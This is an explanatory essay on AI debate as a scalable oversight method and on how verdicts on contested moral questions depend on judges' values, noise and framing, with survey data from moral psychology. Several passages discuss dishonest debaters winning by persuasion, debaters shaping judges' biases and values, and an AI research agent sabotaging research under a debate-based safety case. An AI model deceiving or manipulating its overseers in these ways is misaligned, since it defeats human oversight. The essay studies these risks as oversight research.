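# How AI debate verdicts on contested moral questions depend on the judges, and how debates may change the judges' values

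## How an AI debate reaches a verdict on a moral question

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. AI safety researchers developed debate to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, a problem they call scalable oversight. A person who cannot work out alone whether an answer is right may still see which side has the better case, because each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

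Most work on AI debate so far concerns questions of fact. The stated aim of *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) is to get language models to correctly answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. But the people who first proposed debate also hoped that AI systems would use it to learn human goals and preferences, which quickly raises contested moral questions. These are questions about what is right or good on which informed people disagree and for which there is no agreed answer key. For example, two judges can follow every step of the same debate about whether a country should ban factory farming and give opposite verdicts.

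### The game and the reward

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the procedure as a game. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, before the judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning. The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, for instance to pick whichever debater "said the most useful true thing".

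The verdict then serves as a reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A system can debate a copy of itself many thousands of times and gradually shift towards whatever wins. *AI safety via debate* borrows this technique, called self-play, from programs that learned Go. After training, the system can answer without debating, so the verdicts shape the answers users get even if no user ever sees a debate.

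Because people are slow and expensive judges, Irving and colleagues expected a second model to learn to predict human verdicts and decide most debates. Other researchers use a language model as the judge from the start, as Kenton and colleagues (2024) did in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests the use of a weaker judge's verdict as the training reward for a stronger model's answer.

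This method depends on the hope that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues state as their central claim. If they are right, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly. To support the claim, they picture every possible argument, reply and counter-reply as a tree too large for any judge to read. A debate follows a single path through the tree, but strong debaters choose the path that serves them best, so the result is evidence about the rest. Similarly, a beginner at Go can count the score of a finished game between two masters and learn who probably plays better, without understanding the moves.

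The mathematical version replaces the judge with a quick, error-free procedure *H* that reads a question *q* and some statements and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). With one statement *x*, the answer to *q* is yes if

∃x: H(q, x) = 1,

that is, if some statement would make the judge accept. Add an opponent with a reply *y*, and the condition becomes

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

so the first debater needs a statement that survives every reply. Longer debates add further layers. A judge who only checks one debater's answer can settle the problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect play and enough turns, debate reaches the much larger class PSPACE, everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

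Each of these formulas includes the judge, *H*. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a judge for which perfect play solves it. The proof starts from a problem whose right answers are already defined and chooses the judge to fit them. With a different *H*, perfect play may lead to a different answer. In mathematics, that judge can be called bad because the right answer is already defined, but nobody has a definition of the right answer on factory farming that could be used to choose the judge.

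*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline to compare debate with. A single consultant argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. Half the time, the consultant must argue for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which raters cannot tell true answers from false ones and a system learns to sound truthful whether or not it is.

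*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes several experiments and reports that both human and AI judges have done worse under consultancy than under debate. Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat because the consultant so often argues for the wrong side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) uses a harder baseline, double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither speaker sees the other's case. If judges still do better under debate, the improvement is due to refutation.

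### One debate, on factory farming

Suppose the question is whether a country should ban factory farming, which means raising large numbers of animals in close confinement. Debater A answers yes and debater B answers no.

A argues first that hens and pigs on these farms spend most of their lives in distress, and that cheap meat does not justify it. B could dispute the distress but instead argues that the ban would close domestic farms, shops would import meat from identical farms abroad, and the animals would be no better off. A replies that the ban can cover imports. B answers that meat would then cost a good deal more, and poor households would feel it most. A proposes to compensate them out of taxes. B uses its last statement to argue that a state has no business making its citizens pay, by any route, for the welfare of animals. The debate has then reached its limit, and the judge must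 choose between A and B.

*AI safety via debate* gives an example in which the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge can look up that last claim, unlike the statement that ended the path through the factory-farming debate.

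The earlier statements about how much hens suffer, whether imports would replace domestic meat and how far prices would rise are factual claims, even if the evidence on some of them is poor. The claim that a hen's distress outweighs cheap meat is a value claim, and so is B's last statement about what a state may do. The distinction is not always clear. If A had called the farms cruel, the word would have both described the animals' treatment and condemned it. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) thought that nobody building a machine-learning model could cleanly separate facts from values, and they used questions about what is "better or worse" to cover both.

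A judge comes to the debate with beliefs about what is true and with values, meaning what she cares about and how much. Three judges might decide the debate above for different reasons. The first votes for B because she thinks hens feel very little. The second is sure that hens suffer terribly, but votes for B because he gives animal suffering almost no weight against human interests. The third agrees with the second about every fact but votes for A because her values differ. A good study of pain in birds might change the first judge's vote, but it would not change the second's. Both votes for B produce the same reward, so the training process treats a mistake about hens the same way as a view about what hens are owed.

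The structure of debate also creates a difficulty, because a debate explores one line of argument, while a decision about factory farming has to weigh animal welfare against prices and the limits of state power. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this problem for judgements that draw on several lines of evidence. One debater can summarise all the considerations and the other can attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but Irving and colleagues were unsure whether it works otherwise. People who disagree about factory farming often disagree about how to combine the considerations.

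### What the founders left open

Both founding papers discuss this weakness. Irving and colleagues note that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs in a picture and still doubt that it would work for complex moral questions. They ask whether debate could persuade people to give up mistaken moral sentiments, and they leave experiments on value judgements to future work. They also worry about belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Recchia and colleagues (2025) later examined a closely related problem in *Confirmation bias*.

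The remedies they list include taking a majority vote of randomly chosen judges, giving better judges more weight, training judges, and recording which questions people judge badly. These are sensible remedies for error, so they suit the first judge of the factory-farming debate, who may be wrong about hens. It is much less clear how they would help with the other two, because giving the better judge more weight requires knowing which one is better.

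Irving and Askell thought debate could amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who corrects her biases when somebody points them out could reach less biased verdicts than she would alone, while one who welcomes arguments that flatter his prejudices could reach worse ones. They suspected that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability, but they did not know whether people are above it. They offered the threshold as an intuition and said it might differ from question to question.

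They had less to say about disagreement between judges, partly because they chose to focus mainly on the values of one individual, which was already a hard problem. They did expect values to vary across cultures, and people to go on disagreeing even at what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the views a person would hold after unlimited time, knowledge and correction of bias. In such cases a system could look for an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, hand the matter back for more human deliberation, or do nothing. Doing nothing is often a safe default, and it is debater B's answer on factory farming.

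### Scoring a debate without an answer key

Researchers can test a factual debate because they know the correct answer and the judge doesn't. In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran in full, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a lying debater committed to their answers and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Calculating any of these percentages requires a label that gives the correct digit for each image.

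In an informal trial by Irving and Askell, two debaters who knew theoretical computer science argued over a question in the field before a layperson, who sided with the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater had not noticed. Because the experimenters knew who was lying, they could recognise the verdict as a failure and let judges ask questions throughout the next debate.

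If 70 of 100 judges side with debater A on factory farming, the debate may have helped them see something true, or A may just have been more persuasive. There is no ground-truth label to show which happened. Irving and Askell noted that without another source of truth, there is no way to measure whether debate found it. They proposed starting with verifiable questions and working up from there. They also set aside training on what is good in some objective sense, whether or not people agree with it, because nobody yet has access to such a target.

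Some moral questions have a partial answer key. Irving and Askell discuss a well-known study in which employers received similar CVs under white-sounding and African American-sounding names. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a callback, but most people agree that the name should make no difference, so an experimenter could check whether debate shrinks the effect of the name. Such a check is possible only where people share the relevant principle, which is not the case in the factory-farming debate.

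A commenter on the UK AI Security Institute's forum version of a 2025 safety argument for debate distinguished questions whose true answers are hard to find from questions that have no true answer. The commenter put ethics in the second group, where people can only deliberate about what they want. The commenter did not see this as an objection to debate, because choosing a good way to deliberate about morality is a separate problem from making debate work technically. That seems right as long as developers keep moral questions out of the training, because a developer who rewards systems for winning moral debates has already chosen a way to deliberate, perhaps without noticing.

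### A safety case without value judgements

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging the company's research. They restrict the domain to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude questions that involve value judgements, including moral ones. A typical permitted question is which rule a piece of software should use for storing context. They chose this restriction partly because they expect people to have less systematic bias on the permitted questions.

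The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, and its main claim is that a system trained by debate errs in at most a small fraction of cases. Without correct answers, both the definition and the fraction are meaningless, so the restriction reflects more than a practical difficulty. Buhl and colleagues give up the guarantee on moral questions, but they do not claim that debate fails there, and they ran no experiment that could show that it does.

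The sketch lists good human input among the hardest parts of its case, even inside the domain it covers. Random errors by judges should average out over training, but systematic errors will not. In fields such as mathematics, a developer could compare judges' answers with the truth. Elsewhere, the developer could at least check that their judgements look roughly reasonable and avoid known biases. For a verdict on factory farming, deciding what is "roughly reasonable" would be another moral judgement, made by whoever does the checking. The boundary of the domain is also unclear, because one copy of the system in the sketch helps staff prioritise research directions, which is hard to do without some view of what is worth having.

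Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the sketch, formalises the assumption about judges in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Because people are inconsistent, he treats human judgement as a function *H* from questions to probabilities over answers. He assumes that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Wei Dai asked him how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no ground-truth answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes supply better answers, which gives some evidence about ε. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. The first suggestion works where time and expertise bring people closer to agreement, but moral philosophers have had plenty of both and still disagree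 about animals.

### Whose verdict, and does judging change the judge?

When a moral question has no answer key, the judges can supply one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal analyses of debate already treat human judgements as defining what is correct, and then prove that a few of these judgements are enough to stop a dishonest debater. The proofs therefore work for moral questions too, but the answer depends on who was asked. Buhl and colleagues allow the human judgement in their scheme to be an average or a sample of several judges. Averaging can reduce error when judges are estimating a price, but averaging the second and third judges of the factory-farming debate means deciding how much each of them counts.

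The other question is whether judging changes the judge's values over time. The formulas hold *H* fixed while the debaters improve, but reading the debaters' arguments may change a human judge. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions, or roughly a thousand per person. Irving and colleagues thought it likely that the best debaters would try to influence the judge's biases, which helps if biases are easier to reduce than to inflate and hurts if they are not. In the discussion under UK AISI's post, Dai worried that debaters may lead judges to kinds of question they have never considered, which people answer in confusion or need a lot of time to think about. A judge who has spent months on arguments about the moral standing of hens may come out with different values, either because she learned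 something or because she heard the same arguments so often. If so, it is unclear whose values the system is learning by the end.

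## What it means for a verdict to depend on the judge

A verdict depends on the judge if another judge reading the same transcript would have picked the other side. To measure this, a researcher can show many judges the same transcript and count how often two randomly chosen judges disagree. If each judge saw a separate debate instead, debaters who knew who was judging might argue differently, and the count would include disagreements caused by differences between the transcripts.

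The raw count overstates judge dependence, because the same judge can reach different verdicts on different readings of a debate. Suppose again that 70 of 100 judges side with debater A on factory farming. Those 70 might vote for A on every reading, and the other 30 always for B. Or all 100 might be equally torn, each with a 70% chance of voting for A on any reading. In both cases, two random judges disagree about 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). But on a second reading, the firm judges would repeat their verdicts, while the torn ones would reverse theirs 42% of the time. Disagreement among the torn judges is therefore judge noise, not judge dependence, because replacing one with another wouldn't change the chance of either verdict.

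Let *p* be the probability that a particular judge votes for A on this transcript. Two readings by that judge disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Subtracting the average of this noise from the disagreement between judges gives the definition:

judge dependence = P(two judges disagree) − P(one judge disagrees with herself) = 2 Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of *p* across judges. The result is 0 if every judge has the same *p*. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 if half the judges always vote for A and the other half always vote for B.

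If a judge misreads A's reply about imports the same way every time, her factual error is consistent, so it isn't noise. The error adds to judge dependence if the other judges read the reply correctly. If they all misread it, judge dependence is zero, but the verdict still rests on a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" more broadly, for any unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, including people's mistakes and unclear instructions. That definition doesn't apply to the factory-farming debate, which has no true label.

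### Two judges who have read the debate correctly

Judges can disagree without any error or noise if they weigh considerations differently. Suppose the case for a ban in the transcript scores +0.8 on suffering, −0.6 on liberty and −0.5 on tradition, on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favor). Each judge multiplies each score by how much she cares about that consideration, adds up the results and votes for the ban if the total is above zero.

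| | Weight on suffering | Weight on liberty | Weight on tradition | Total | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.56 − 0.12 − 0.05 = +0.39 | For the ban |
| Second judge | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.24 − 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.14 | Against |

The two judges agree on the strength and direction of every argument, so more careful reading would not resolve their disagreement. Better evidence of suffering would not resolve it either, because even if A had made the strongest possible case on suffering, at +1, the second judge's total would rise only to −0.08.

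Real judges may not add things up like this. Some people reject any option that violates liberty, whatever its benefits. But researchers fit such models to moral choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, describing each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The researchers modelled each person's choice as a weighted sum of the differences between the patients in these features, where the sum determines the odds of choosing one patient over the other.

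The same step adds noise to the example. If the log-odds of a vote for the ban equal the total divided by 0.2 (another invented number), the first judge votes for the ban 88% of the time and the second 33% of the time. The judges disagree with each other on 63% of readings and with themselves on an average of 33%, so judge dependence is the difference, 30 percentage points. The second judge disagrees with itself about twice as often as the first because its total is closer to zero.

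### Why noise has to come first

Keswani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed more than 400 people the same comparisons repeatedly over three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and they were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured one patient. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then asked them again six to eight days later. In 14% of cases, the second rating fell on the opposite side of the scale's midpoint from the first. A researcher who asked two groups of people once each would have counted all of this inconsistency as disagreement between people.

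AI judges are noisy too. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had four AI models say who was at fault. They ran each dilemma three times without changes. GPT-4.1's verdict varied between runs on 4% of the dilemmas, and DeepSeek V3's on 13%. Two different models disagreed on 29% of dilemmas on average. We need the repeated runs to know that noise cannot explain most of this disagreement.

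Published measures of noise are not interchangeable, and few fit the definition above. A judge who departs from her usual answer 20% of the time disagrees with herself on 32% of pairs of readings, so the rate of departure is lower than the rate of disagreement between readings. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted a dilemma as noisy if any of three runs differed, which gives a higher figure than comparing two runs. They found that trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, and concluded that these changes were largely within the noise. But they compared each edited version with the majority verdict of the three original runs, and a single original run would differ from that majority less often than their noise figure implies. Trivial edits may therefore matter a little more than they concluded.

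Noise can also be much larger. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when two small OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times, 45% of the variance in scores was noise within a question. Researchers rarely report checking for noise. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers in a computational linguistics archive, of which 56 reported whether the same person would label the same item the same way twice.

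### Order, wording and answer format

A judge's verdicts may also depend consistently on how the debate is presented, such as which side speaks first. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that human judges of AI debates with known answers picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 instead favoured the side that spoke last. If some judges favour the first speaker and others the last, the difference adds to judge dependence, although it has nothing to do with factory farming. If they all favour the first speaker, their shared bias makes them agree more often.

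Running every debate in both orders and averaging the results cancels a constant preference for the side presented first or second, but order can also matter in less regular ways. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) found a significant preference of this kind in eight of the AI judges it tested, and reversing the parties' order also changed individual results in ways that this preference could not explain. The effect of order may shrink over a long debate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), AI agents leaned right at first if the Republican agent opened and left if the Democrat did, but this difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks.

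Wording and instructions had larger effects than trivial edits in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. Retelling a dilemma from another point of view, or without the forum's jargon, changed 24% of verdicts. Even when the story stayed the same, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 23%, as did moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt. These figures are not far below the 29% disagreement between models. A researcher who tested two models with different formats could easily mistake an effect of the format for a difference in moral outlook.

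Verdicts were least stable on the dilemmas in which a model had initially blamed nobody. In one, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four blamed him.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten of them on established moral dilemmas, with 1.35 million calls in all. A coherent judge who says yes to "do you approve?" should say no to "do you oppose?", but many models do not. The cause is hard to identify because "yes" is a verdict, a word and an option at a particular position in the prompt, and any of these could produce the bias.

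To separate a model's support for an action from its bias towards particular answers, Huang varied the question, the order of the options and the labels independently. In the simplest comparison, suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time when asked whether it approves of an action, and "no" 40% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. A pull towards "yes" raises the first number and lowers the second, so it cancels out in the sum, and 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 estimates the model's support for the action. The difference, 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, estimates the pull. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91 on a scale from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased at −0.08, but relabelling the options A and B revealed a pull of +0.42 towards whichever verdict was affirmative.

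That pull matters in debates because one side usually argues "yes". A judge like Luna might favour A when asked whether to ban factory farming and B when asked whether to keep allowing it, even though the arguments are the same. Huang found that these biases are largest where a model is close to undecided and disappear where it is decided. In the example above, a pull of 0.2 towards "yes" would turn the second judge's −0.14 into a vote for the ban, but the first judge's vote would stay the same with a pull of 0.2 in either direction.

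Letting the judge answer in its own words seems to help, if it still has to make a choice. Huang had models choose between two courses of action in free text, and two other models classified the answers. The classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time, and the results matched the models' graded ratings well. van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the dilemma, with no instruction to judge it, and more than half the verdicts changed. Some of that change may be misclassification, since two people sorting the free-text replies into the five verdicts agreed on only 66% of them. Huang's set-up is closer to a debate, because a debate judge has to pick a side.

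A judge's verdict can also depend on whether it sees other judges' verdicts first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models discuss 1,000 dilemmas that had divided the forum's readers and give the verdicts themselves. When two models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3% of dilemmas. When they answered in turn, each earlier verdict in the round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing the same verdict by about nine. Since the procedure affects how easily a model seems to be swayed, a study of judge dependence should have judges decide separately. The researchers ran each debate once and acknowledge that a second run might give different results on individual dilemmas.

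### Splitting the variance

One experiment can separate most of these influences. In a crossed design, every judge reads every transcript, and some transcripts come round twice. Code each verdict as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and write the verdict of judge *j* on transcript *t* at reading *r* as

Y(t, j, r) = μ + T(t) + J(j) + TJ(t, j) + e(t, j, r),

where μ is the overall average. The variance in verdicts then splits into four parts, for transcript, judge, their interaction and noise. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses the same split to compare human and AI raters.

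If the transcript part is large, nearly all judges say "yes" to some cases and nearly none do to others, so it hardly matters who judges. If the judge part is large, some judges say "yes" more readily than others, whatever the debate is about. A designer should then look for a procedural bias, and could check for one by recoding the verdicts as "first speaker won" or "second speaker won". The interaction is large when judges differ about which cases deserve a "yes". Noise is the easiest part to deal with, because more readings average it out.

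Disagreement about values tends to appear in the interaction between judge and debate. Suppose the two judges from the example also hear a debate about whether shops should close on a traditional day of rest, and the transcript scores 0 on suffering, −0.6 on liberty and +0.9 on tradition. The first judge's total is −0.03 and the second's is +0.18, so this time the first votes "no" and the second votes "yes". Each judge has now voted "yes" in one of the two debates, so the judge part of the variance is zero. A designer who compared only how often the judges vote "yes" would think they were interchangeable, even though they disagreed in both debates.

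The second readings are essential because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, a design with a single run cannot compute its own noise floor. If each judge reads each transcript only once, a verdict that is unusual for that judge and that case might reflect either her values or a passing lapse. For yes-or-no verdicts, the same split works better on the log-odds than on the raw votes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) models a survey of 132 people this way, with one random term for each participant and another for each scenario. A designer of debates would also need a term for the interaction between judge and case.

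A researcher who has no second readings can use what she knows about the judges instead. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, built a statistical model that discards noisy labels but keeps disagreements that follow people's backgrounds. On synthetic data, it recovered the right labels better than older methods did. The model would probably classify a thoughtful judge's labels as noise if she disagreed with everyone else of her background.

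The most complete recent example comes from psychiatry. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 open language models with various prompts and scoring rules to make 880 raters, and gave them all the same 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%. Differences in how the models rated particular people explained another 8.1%. Answer format affected some models differently from others, which explained a further 15.8%, so no single correction for format would suit every model.

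Even raters that met a common standard of accuracy disagreed about 40% of people on average when judging who was depressed. Nearly all of this disagreement arose because some raters flagged many more people than others. When Lin made every rater flag the same number, they still disagreed about 18%. Using 40 interviews with known questionnaire scores to reset the raters' thresholds cut the disagreement from 40% to 20%. A designer of moral debates cannot do the same, because nobody has a set of contested moral questions with known answers. She could force all judges to say "yes" equally often, but that would assume their rates should be the same.

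### Three hard cases

One judge voted against the ban because she thought hens feel very little. Another judge might share her values but think hens suffer a great deal. Their verdicts would differ consistently, so this would be judge dependence, but it would come from a disagreement about a fact. A researcher can test for that by telling both judges to assume a particular level of suffering and asking again. If they now agree, the disagreement was factual. The test is imperfect because people do not always manage to reason from an assumption they reject.

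Two judges may also share values and factual beliefs but read a word differently. If A calls the farms cruel, one judge may take this to mean that farmers want the animals to suffer, and the other only that they cause suffering they could avoid. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists three sources of disagreement among people who label texts: a badly designed task, ambiguity in the text, and differences in perspective. This case is an example of ambiguity, so replacing "cruel" with each of its meanings in turn should resolve the disagreement. If the judges then argue over which meaning is proper because they disagree about what deserves the condemnation the word carries, they do not share values after all.

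The hardest case is a judge who votes against the ban today but would vote for it after thinking about it for a week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that philosophers need not worry about unstable judgments if people change their minds for reasons. Counting her change as noise would treat reflection as a defect, but calling her a different judge seems strange. It is probably best to attach a condition to every verdict, such as "after one reading" or "after a week", and to measure judge dependence separately under each. Recording her verdict after each of several readings would help to tell reflection from noise, since a judge who has changed her mind should keep her new view, while a noisy one would go back and forth. A lasting change still does not prove that she had good reasons. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients over time,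 which could be a considered simplification or just fatigue.

### Does a single verdict report only the judge?

Verdicts on contested moral questions vary with the judges' values, so a single judge's verdict is evidence about that judge. This dependence alone doesn't show that the verdict is uninformative about the case.

The first premise is plausible, but disagreement alone does not establish it. The 29% disagreement between models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study exceeds the noise, but the models may have interpreted the dilemmas differently rather than held different values. To show that values are responsible, a researcher would have to subtract the noise, balance the order and wording, specify the facts, define the terms, and then check that the remaining disagreement matches differences in values she has measured separately. People's moral judgments do differ by culture and ideology,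 so some version of the premise is very likely true.

The second premise is partly true, since a vote for the ban is some evidence that the judge cares about suffering. But the words "and not the case" are wrong, because a verdict can depend on both the judge and the case. The first judge would vote against the ban if the transcript's support on suffering fell from 0.8 to below about 0.24. The second would vote for it if A completely answered the objection from liberty, since her total would rise to +0.04. Anyone who knows the judge's weights can therefore learn something about the debate from each vote. Even in Lin's study, where the rater mattered more than the patient, average scores across 330 of the raters accounted for about half the variance in patients' reports about themselves.

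A defender of the argument might reply that "the case" means the right answer, not just the strength of the arguments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong give this reply some support. They argue that if a person gives incompatible judgments of the same act on two occasions, the judgments cannot both be correct, and we have little reason to trust either without an independent way to tell which is correct. They compare this to disagreement between equally competent people. Such disagreement is a good reason to be less confident in each judge, but one of them may still be right. And if there is no right answer about factory farming, no judge can be blamed for failing to report it.

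You can't tell from one verdict how much of it came from the judge and how much from the debate. The second judge might vote against the ban because she gives tradition more weight than suffering, or because debater A argued poorly. A system trained only on her verdicts will learn to weigh the two as she does, and will do so more reliably the more debates she decides.

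## How culture, ideology and moral intuitions divide judges

The second judge of the factory-farming debate gave tradition four times as much weight as the first judge did. Those weights are fictional, but psychologists have measured real differences of this kind between countries and between political camps. Most of their evidence comes from questionnaires and short dilemmas. Some researchers have also asked people to read and rate arguments, which is closer to what a debate judge does.

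### Moral dilemmas in 130 countries

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports some of the best-known data on moral differences between cultures, collected through an online game about self-driving cars. In each dilemma, a car with failed brakes would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and players clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied in nine factors, including the number of lives at stake, the characters' ages and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Between June 2016 and December 2017, about 2.3 million people made 39.6 million choices.

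Awad and colleagues calculated how much each factor changed a group's chance of survival. Worldwide, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be saved than old ones. Every choice saves one group and kills the other, so people saved the younger group about three times in four. They also strongly preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

The researchers compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence. Respondents in the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for saving the young. Those in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets and a stronger one for saving women. Translation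 probably doesn't explain the clusters, because they also appeared among respondents who relied only on the pictures. People in countries culturally closer to the United States also tended to answer more like Americans, with a correlation of 0.49.

These clusters may divide a group of judges less than the chart that compares them suggests. The chart uses standardised scores, which show how far a country is from the average relative to the spread between countries, so a small difference looks large if all countries are close together. On the original scale, the preference for saving more lives ran from roughly 0.4 in some countries, where people saved the larger group in about 70% of choices, to 0.6 in others, where they did so in about 80%.

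If every dilemma split people in these proportions, two people from the same country would disagree 42% of the time in the first country and 32% in the second, or 37% on average. Two people from different countries would disagree 38% of the time. The preference for saving law-abiding pedestrians varied more, from roughly 0.1 to 0.4, but the same calculation gives 46% disagreement within countries and 48% between them. Some of this disagreement is judge noise, but nearly all of it would remain if every judge came from the same country.

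Personal background also mattered little. Almost half a million respondents reported their age, education, gender, income, politics and religious views. None of these traits had an effect as large as 0.1 on any of the nine preferences, and none reversed a preference. For example, conservatives and progressives both preferred to save the young.

The respondents chose to take part, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match the US population on age, gender, income and education, and nearly all the effects kept their direction and order. Reweighting can't correct for other traits that lead people to visit a website about car-crash dilemmas, but the clusters match older maps of world cultures, which suggests that the results don't depend only on who took part.

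The forced choice between two outcomes also hides the common moral view that age should be irrelevant. Germany's 2017 ethical rules for automated driving, for example, prohibit any distinction by age. A respondent who agreed with these rules could not say so in the game. She could only ignore age when choosing, so her answers would look like those of someone who had never thought about whether age matters. A debate judge who rejects both debaters' answers likewise cannot express that view in a verdict.

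Unlike judges of a real debate, respondents in the game knew for certain who would die, so they could not disagree about the facts. They also heard no arguments. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean measure of values, but it can't show whether someone who saves the young would change her mind after hearing a good case for saving the old.

### Moral foundations and political ideology

Car crashes involve few of the values that people argue about in politics, and moral foundations theory covers more of them. According to the theory, people everywhere share several kinds of moral intuition that evolved in response to recurring social problems, but cultures weight them differently. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* lists the five original foundations as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care is about protecting others from suffering, and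 purity is about keeping things sacred and avoiding contamination.

In *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed the current questionnaire from data on 25 populations. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes the societies that psychologists have studied most. Atari and colleagues found that fairness combined two separate foundations, equality (people should get the same) and proportionality (people should get what they have earned), so the questionnaire measures six foundations. Respondents rate how well each of its 36 statements describes them on a scale from 1 to 5.

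According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, progressives prioritise care and especially equality, while conservatives treat all six moral foundations as important and rate loyalty, authority and purity much higher than progressives do. Both sides value proportionality.

A conservative judge who gives weight to authority may therefore care about suffering as much as a progressive judge does. Two judges could each score 4 out of 5 on care and still vote differently because one scored 4 on authority and the other scored 2. Judges can also endorse every value on the questionnaire, but they have to choose between values when they reach a verdict.

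Votes on factory farming are hard to predict from these scores. Debater A's argument about distress appeals to care, but debater B's point that more expensive meat would hurt poor households appeals to equality, so a progressive judge has reasons to vote either way. B's last argument, about what a state may make its citizens pay for, appeals to liberty. Some researchers have proposed liberty as another foundation, but it isn't one of the six in the questionnaire. A judge may also score high on care but have only people in mind, like the one who was sure that hens suffer terribly but voted against the ban.

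Researchers also disagree about whether the moral foundations are the same everywhere. Comparing two countries' scores requires measurement invariance, meaning that the questions relate to the foundations in the same way in both countries. If a question about loyalty measures obedience in one country and friendship in another, equal scores don't show that people in both countries value loyalty equally.

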